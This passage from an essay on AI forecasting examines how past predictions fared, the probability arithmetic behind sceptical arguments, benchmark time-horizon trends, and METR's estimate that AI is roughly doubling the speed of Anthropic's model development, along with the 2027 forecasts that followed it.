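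Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, the best-known aggressive scenario, was published in April 2025 and described superhuman AI arriving within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75% as more data came in. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

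Forecasters still rarely grade their own predictions strictly. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, graded its ten predictions for the past year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its latest list ends with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that this prediction comes with no definition, so nobody will be able to grade it in a year's time.

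## What the record can teach about today's arguments

People who argue about AI today often use this history to judge which side has the better record. Optimists recall that sceptics thought no computer would ever translate well, and sceptics recall that experts have been promising human-level AI since 1956. Both are right, but the history happened only once, and a single development, deep learning, settled many of the disputes together.

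### The hazards of a single history

Hindsight makes the winning arguments look stronger than they were. Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing models that extend a pattern into the future by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. They tried this on Robin Hanson's idea that past revolutions, such as farming and industry, form a series that can be used to predict the date of the next one. With a different climate or less coal in Europe, those revolutions could have come at quite different times, so their dates look too accidental to support a forecast. Moore's law did better because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it.

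The same check works on the verdicts in this history. If few people had wanted realistic video games, nobody would have mass-produced cheap graphics chips, and neural networks might have gone on looking useless for another ten or fifteen years. Dreyfus, Lanier and Allen would then have much better reputations in 2026, with exactly the same arguments. Moravec's belief that faster machines would make AI better would probably still have come true, only later. Verdicts about dates seem to depend more on luck than verdicts about reasons do.

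Another hazard is that people remember striking arguments and lucky dates. If 100 forecasters had each picked a random year between 2015 and 2064, about ten would have chosen one within two years of 2026, and some of them would now seem wise. The sceptics on record are also probably bolder than most sceptics were, since cautious researchers had less reason to publish.

Vague claims give the scorer too much freedom. Armstrong and colleagues advise turning each argument into a prediction that could prove false, even if the argument's author would object. For example, they read Lucas's argument about Gödel's theorem as predicting that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AI. Few engineers would now list self-reference among their main problems. But Lucas never made that prediction, and a more sympathetic reader could have derived one that held up better.

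### Three routes, each probably blocked

Allen and Greaves thought that all three of their routes to AI software would stay closed until at least 2045. Someone could make a similar argument now about AGI by 2035. Perhaps larger language models won't get there, nor will systems that learn mainly from their own experience, nor will AI that automates AI research. Suppose a sceptic gives each route an 80% chance of being blocked. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are blocked is

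0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%.

Someone who is fairly confident about each route separately should therefore be close to undecided about the whole. This is easy to miss because each of the three arguments feels convincing as you read it.

But the routes probably aren't independent. All three need chips and electricity, and all three might need some ability that nobody knows how to build. A simple way to include this is to suppose that with probability c a single shared cause decides all three routes together, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that all are blocked becomes

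0.8 × c + 0.512 × (1 − c).

| Chance that one shared cause decides everything (c) | All three blocked | At least one open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

The dependence can also be negative. If at most one of the routes could work, the chance that all are blocked is only 1 − 3 × 0.2, or 40%. The same three judgments are therefore consistent with any chance from 40% to 80%, so the sceptic has to argue for how the obstacles are related as well as for each obstacle.

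The list of routes may also be incomplete, as Allen and Greaves's was. A fourth independent route with the same odds would lower the 51% to 41%.

Correlation also limits what anyone can learn from old failures. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials n related ones are worth with

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between any two of them. Ten sceptical arguments that failed together, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about 1.2 independent failures. The 0.8 is a guess, but the arguments from common sense, speech, brittleness and brain science all lost ground for much the same reason. The optimists' successes shrink by the same arithmetic.

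### Models that do not learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in 2025 that language models don't improve on the job as people do. A new employee is often little use in the first week and very useful after six months. Patel compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so anything it learns during a job has to be kept in notes or in the text it is processing.

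This resembles the old complaint that expert systems contained only what specialists had typed in, and Dreyfus's view that skill comes from experience that changes how a person sees a situation. The likeness fails because an expert system could do nothing with a fact outside its rules, while a language model can read a company's manual and follow much of it straight away. Developers also replace their models every few months. The gap is real, as the score of zero for long-term memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' test suggests, but it is far narrower than what Dreyfus thought computers lacked.

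Patel still holds this view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that the missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that people are naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. A reader who uses AI at work every day had told him that his larger claims didn't match what the reader was seeing. Yet Patel has changed his forecast a great deal, which shows that someone can believe a weakness is real without expecting it to last. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030. He thinks AI could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and then make many years' worth of progress in one.

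The argument that AI remains unreliable on long tasks goes back to Lanier and Ray. They expected bigger programs to be harder to keep working, but larger trained models have generally become more reliable, so today's version of the argument is about how fast reliability will improve. Such claims can go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

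### A missing idea

Some researchers expect the current method to stall until someone has a new idea. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His argument closely resembles Dreyfus's point that early successes don't guarantee further progress.

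AI research today differs from that of Dreyfus's time in two important ways. Researchers in the 1970s had no way to measure how much better a larger SHRDLU would be, but researchers can now use scaling laws to forecast at least a larger model's prediction error. And if progress stalled now, thousands of well-funded researchers would look for the missing idea, whereas earlier stalls drove money and students away.

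"It needs a new idea" is also a poor argument for a late date unless new ideas are rare. The five large advances that could count towards Yudkowsky's "about ten" insights, from training on graphics chips to reinforcement learning on checkable problems, arrived between about 2012 and 2024, or one every three years. If such ideas keep coming at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is

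1 − e^(−5/3) ≈ 81%.

If AGI needs three more ideas, the chance of getting them all within five years is only 23%. The calculation is crude, and it uses ideas chosen in hindsight because they had worked. Still, it shows that the sceptic needs to say roughly how many ideas are missing.

### Electricity and experiments

The claim that energy will limit AI is a new version of the Malthusian objection on Kurzweil's list. Kurzweil replied that the physical limits are distant, but this doesn't answer today's sceptics, who worry about how fast companies can build power stations and connect them to the grid.

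Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits. That is about 200 times the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size in a little over three years, around the end of 2029. On those numbers, there is little reason to expect electricity supply to slow growth before then, but good reason to doubt that it can support the same rate in the 2030s.

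The argument about experiments is harder to dismiss. A researcher with a clever idea still has to test it, which takes time on expensive chips. The argument is closely related to Naam's, that each improvement gets harder to find. Naam had to invent numbers because no AI was doing AI research when he wrote, but some measurements now exist.

### Benchmark trends

Optimists have long extrapolated from trends, and many still do. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, points out that time horizons once doubled every seven months but have doubled about every 3.5 months in more recent models. It warns that the data cover only coding tasks, which companies work especially hard on.

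A 12-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would reach about 420 hours in three years, or ten to eleven working weeks. Doubling every 3.5 months would bring it to 15,000 hours, more than seven working years. A date forecast from such a chart therefore depends on which part of the line the forecaster extends.

Kurzweil's curves had the same weakness. The new charts are better evidence in one respect, because benchmarks measure something an AI can do and not just the price of computing. But benchmarks stop showing progress once AIs reach the top score, a limit that prices don't have, and they leave out abilities that nobody can grade.

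The trend also has no agreed endpoint. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it unclear what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Earlier in the year, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster measured progress. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. He based that change on judgment, perhaps sensibly, rather than on the trend. At his estimated doubling time of four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

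### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky could only argue in the abstract about whether AI would rapidly improve itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the beginning of such a process.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up and that other causes were more important in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't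 the explanation.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the ratio is 1.4.

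Some of the supporting evidence is weaker still. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But in a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

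Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a 12-fold figure is nevertheless about what the doubling implies. (She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment.) Her reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Compute isn't growing any faster, so algorithms must supply the whole speed-up. If they used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3.
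2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing for experiments doesn't change, progress rises with the square root of the work. Going 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase is now perhaps tenfold.

The second step matters most for what happens next. Compare it with a model in which 30% of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry:

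speed of progress = 1 / (0.3 + 0.7 / speed of researchers).

| Speed of researchers | Progress, square-root rule | Progress, 30% fixed waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.3 |

Both rules fit a tenfold increase in researchers' speed about equally well. They disagree completely about the future, because one leaves room for an explosion and in the other most of the gain has already happened. (Neither column includes the third step, that ideas get harder to find.)

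Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, which some economists hold, but that bottlenecks could still appear later. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

### Other explanations

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), thinks Anthropic's faster progress may repeat a speed-up that OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's rate didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. Each company may simply have had one speed-up from training models to reason. If so, the new rate should hold steady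 rather than keep rising.

Another possibility is a jump due to one unusually strong family of models, Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart this way in *dprkay's Shortform*, and it fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but says the scores of unreleased models rule it out.

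METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for *training* as an explanation for the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that companies also use computing for experiments and thinks this is a likely driver. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions don't mean that the evidence is weak. METR controlled its own conclusions and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and even some close observers had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models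 had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. But readers who accept the 80% figure are relying on a small team's judgment, because they have no calculation to check.

### A forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published its new forecast. Lifland and colleagues define a "superhuman AI researcher" as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Before the report, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

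They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's judgment about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
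| Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among the methods is less impressive than it looks. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and several on METR's estimate, so they can all be wrong together.

The last row has a further problem. Three months earlier, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance under the project's most aggressive model. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures in which this happened and took the date from those. That is legitimate if the model is sound, but a model that rated the actual outcome so unlikely may be unsound, and then its rarest runs are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues look for what went wrong with the model and reach no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up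 of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

Tadepalli mainly objects to the next step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything. People with late forecasts usually say that this step needs data from the rest of the world, such as records of how experts do their jobs, and METR's assessment has no bearing on that claim. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance and thinks some people are overreacting, but he also considers it clearly wrong to rule out superintelligence next year.

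The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people will argue over whether the slowdown was substantial. Goertzel's 2006 forecast had a similar escape clause.

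### Choosing between a slow and a fast model

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how far METR's finding should move anyone. Take two rough models. In the fast one, AI can replace the best AI researchers by 2030, and in the slow one it can't do so until after 2040. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if fast / chance of the finding if slow).

Everything depends on the two chances in the brackets, and nobody can look them up. The table tries four pairs.

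| Chance of the finding if fast | Chance if slow | Ratio | Belief in fast model, starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| 13.6% | 10.45% | 1.3 | 57% | 25% |

The second row is for someone who finds nostalgebraist's explanation plausible, since a late benefit from reasoning models could produce the same chart even if AI progress is slow. The third row uses the 4% from the AI Futures Project's old model. The finding surprised even people who expected fast progress, but it can still be strong evidence if it would have surprised everyone else much more.

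The fourth row starts from the third and adds a 10% chance that the measurement would have shown a doubling anyway, for a reason unrelated to either model. The chance of seeing a doubling becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 if fast and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 if slow, so the ratio falls from 8 to 1.3. When a result is very unlikely under both models, even a small chance of a misleading measurement makes up most of the chance of seeing that result. This is why the redactions matter so much. Better access for outsiders could move a reader from the fourth row towards the third, or show that the fourth was right.

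Counting the same evidence twice is as dangerous as misjudging it. Three independent findings, each three times as likely if the fast model is true as if it is false, would raise a 50% belief in that model to 96%. If all three reflect the same fact, the belief should rise only to 75%.

Even the outcome may not do much to settle today's arguments. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts it at about 20%. If there is no explosion by then, Erdil will have given that outcome a chance of about 80% and Kokotajlo at most 50%, so it would favor Erdil's forecast by a factor of at least 1.6. Their nearer predictions are more useful for judging between them. By next year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store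 and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

### Do old failures count against new sceptics?

There is a good case that the old sceptics' failures count for little against today's sceptics, who mostly aren't repeating the old claims. Searle denied that any program could understand, and Allen and Greaves thought AI had to wait for brain science. Erdil accepts a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which would have made him a wild optimist in 2005. It would be unfair to judge him by the mistakes of people he disagrees with. The old failures were also largely one failure, and the old sceptics were right about dates for a long time, since anyone who bet each year from 1956 to 2020 that AGI would not arrive won every bet.

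The case against today's sceptics starts with a mistake that earlier sceptics kept making. They argued that machines couldn't do a task because they lacked something people use to do it, such as a body for Dreyfus or self-awareness for Shermer. These arguments depended on the assumption that there was no other way to do the task, which hardly anyone defended. "Models don't learn on the job, so they can't replace researchers" has the same form. It may still be true, but its defenders need to explain why notes, long inputs and frequent retraining won't be enough.

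Forecasts have also been tested since deep learning became dominant. Todd scored those from the past 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, even though they already knew neural networks well. Their misses are correlated too, but video-game hardware and the surprise of 2012 can't explain them. However, the misses mostly concern tasks with checkable answers, not the wider economy.

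The old record therefore counts most against the claim that AI can't do some checkable task because it lacks a human ability. It counts much less against the claim that companies will take a long time to get reliable work out of AI when the results are hard to check. AI research includes both easy-to-check and hard-to-check work, and the disagreement about 2027 is largely about how much the hard-to-check work will slow down the rest.
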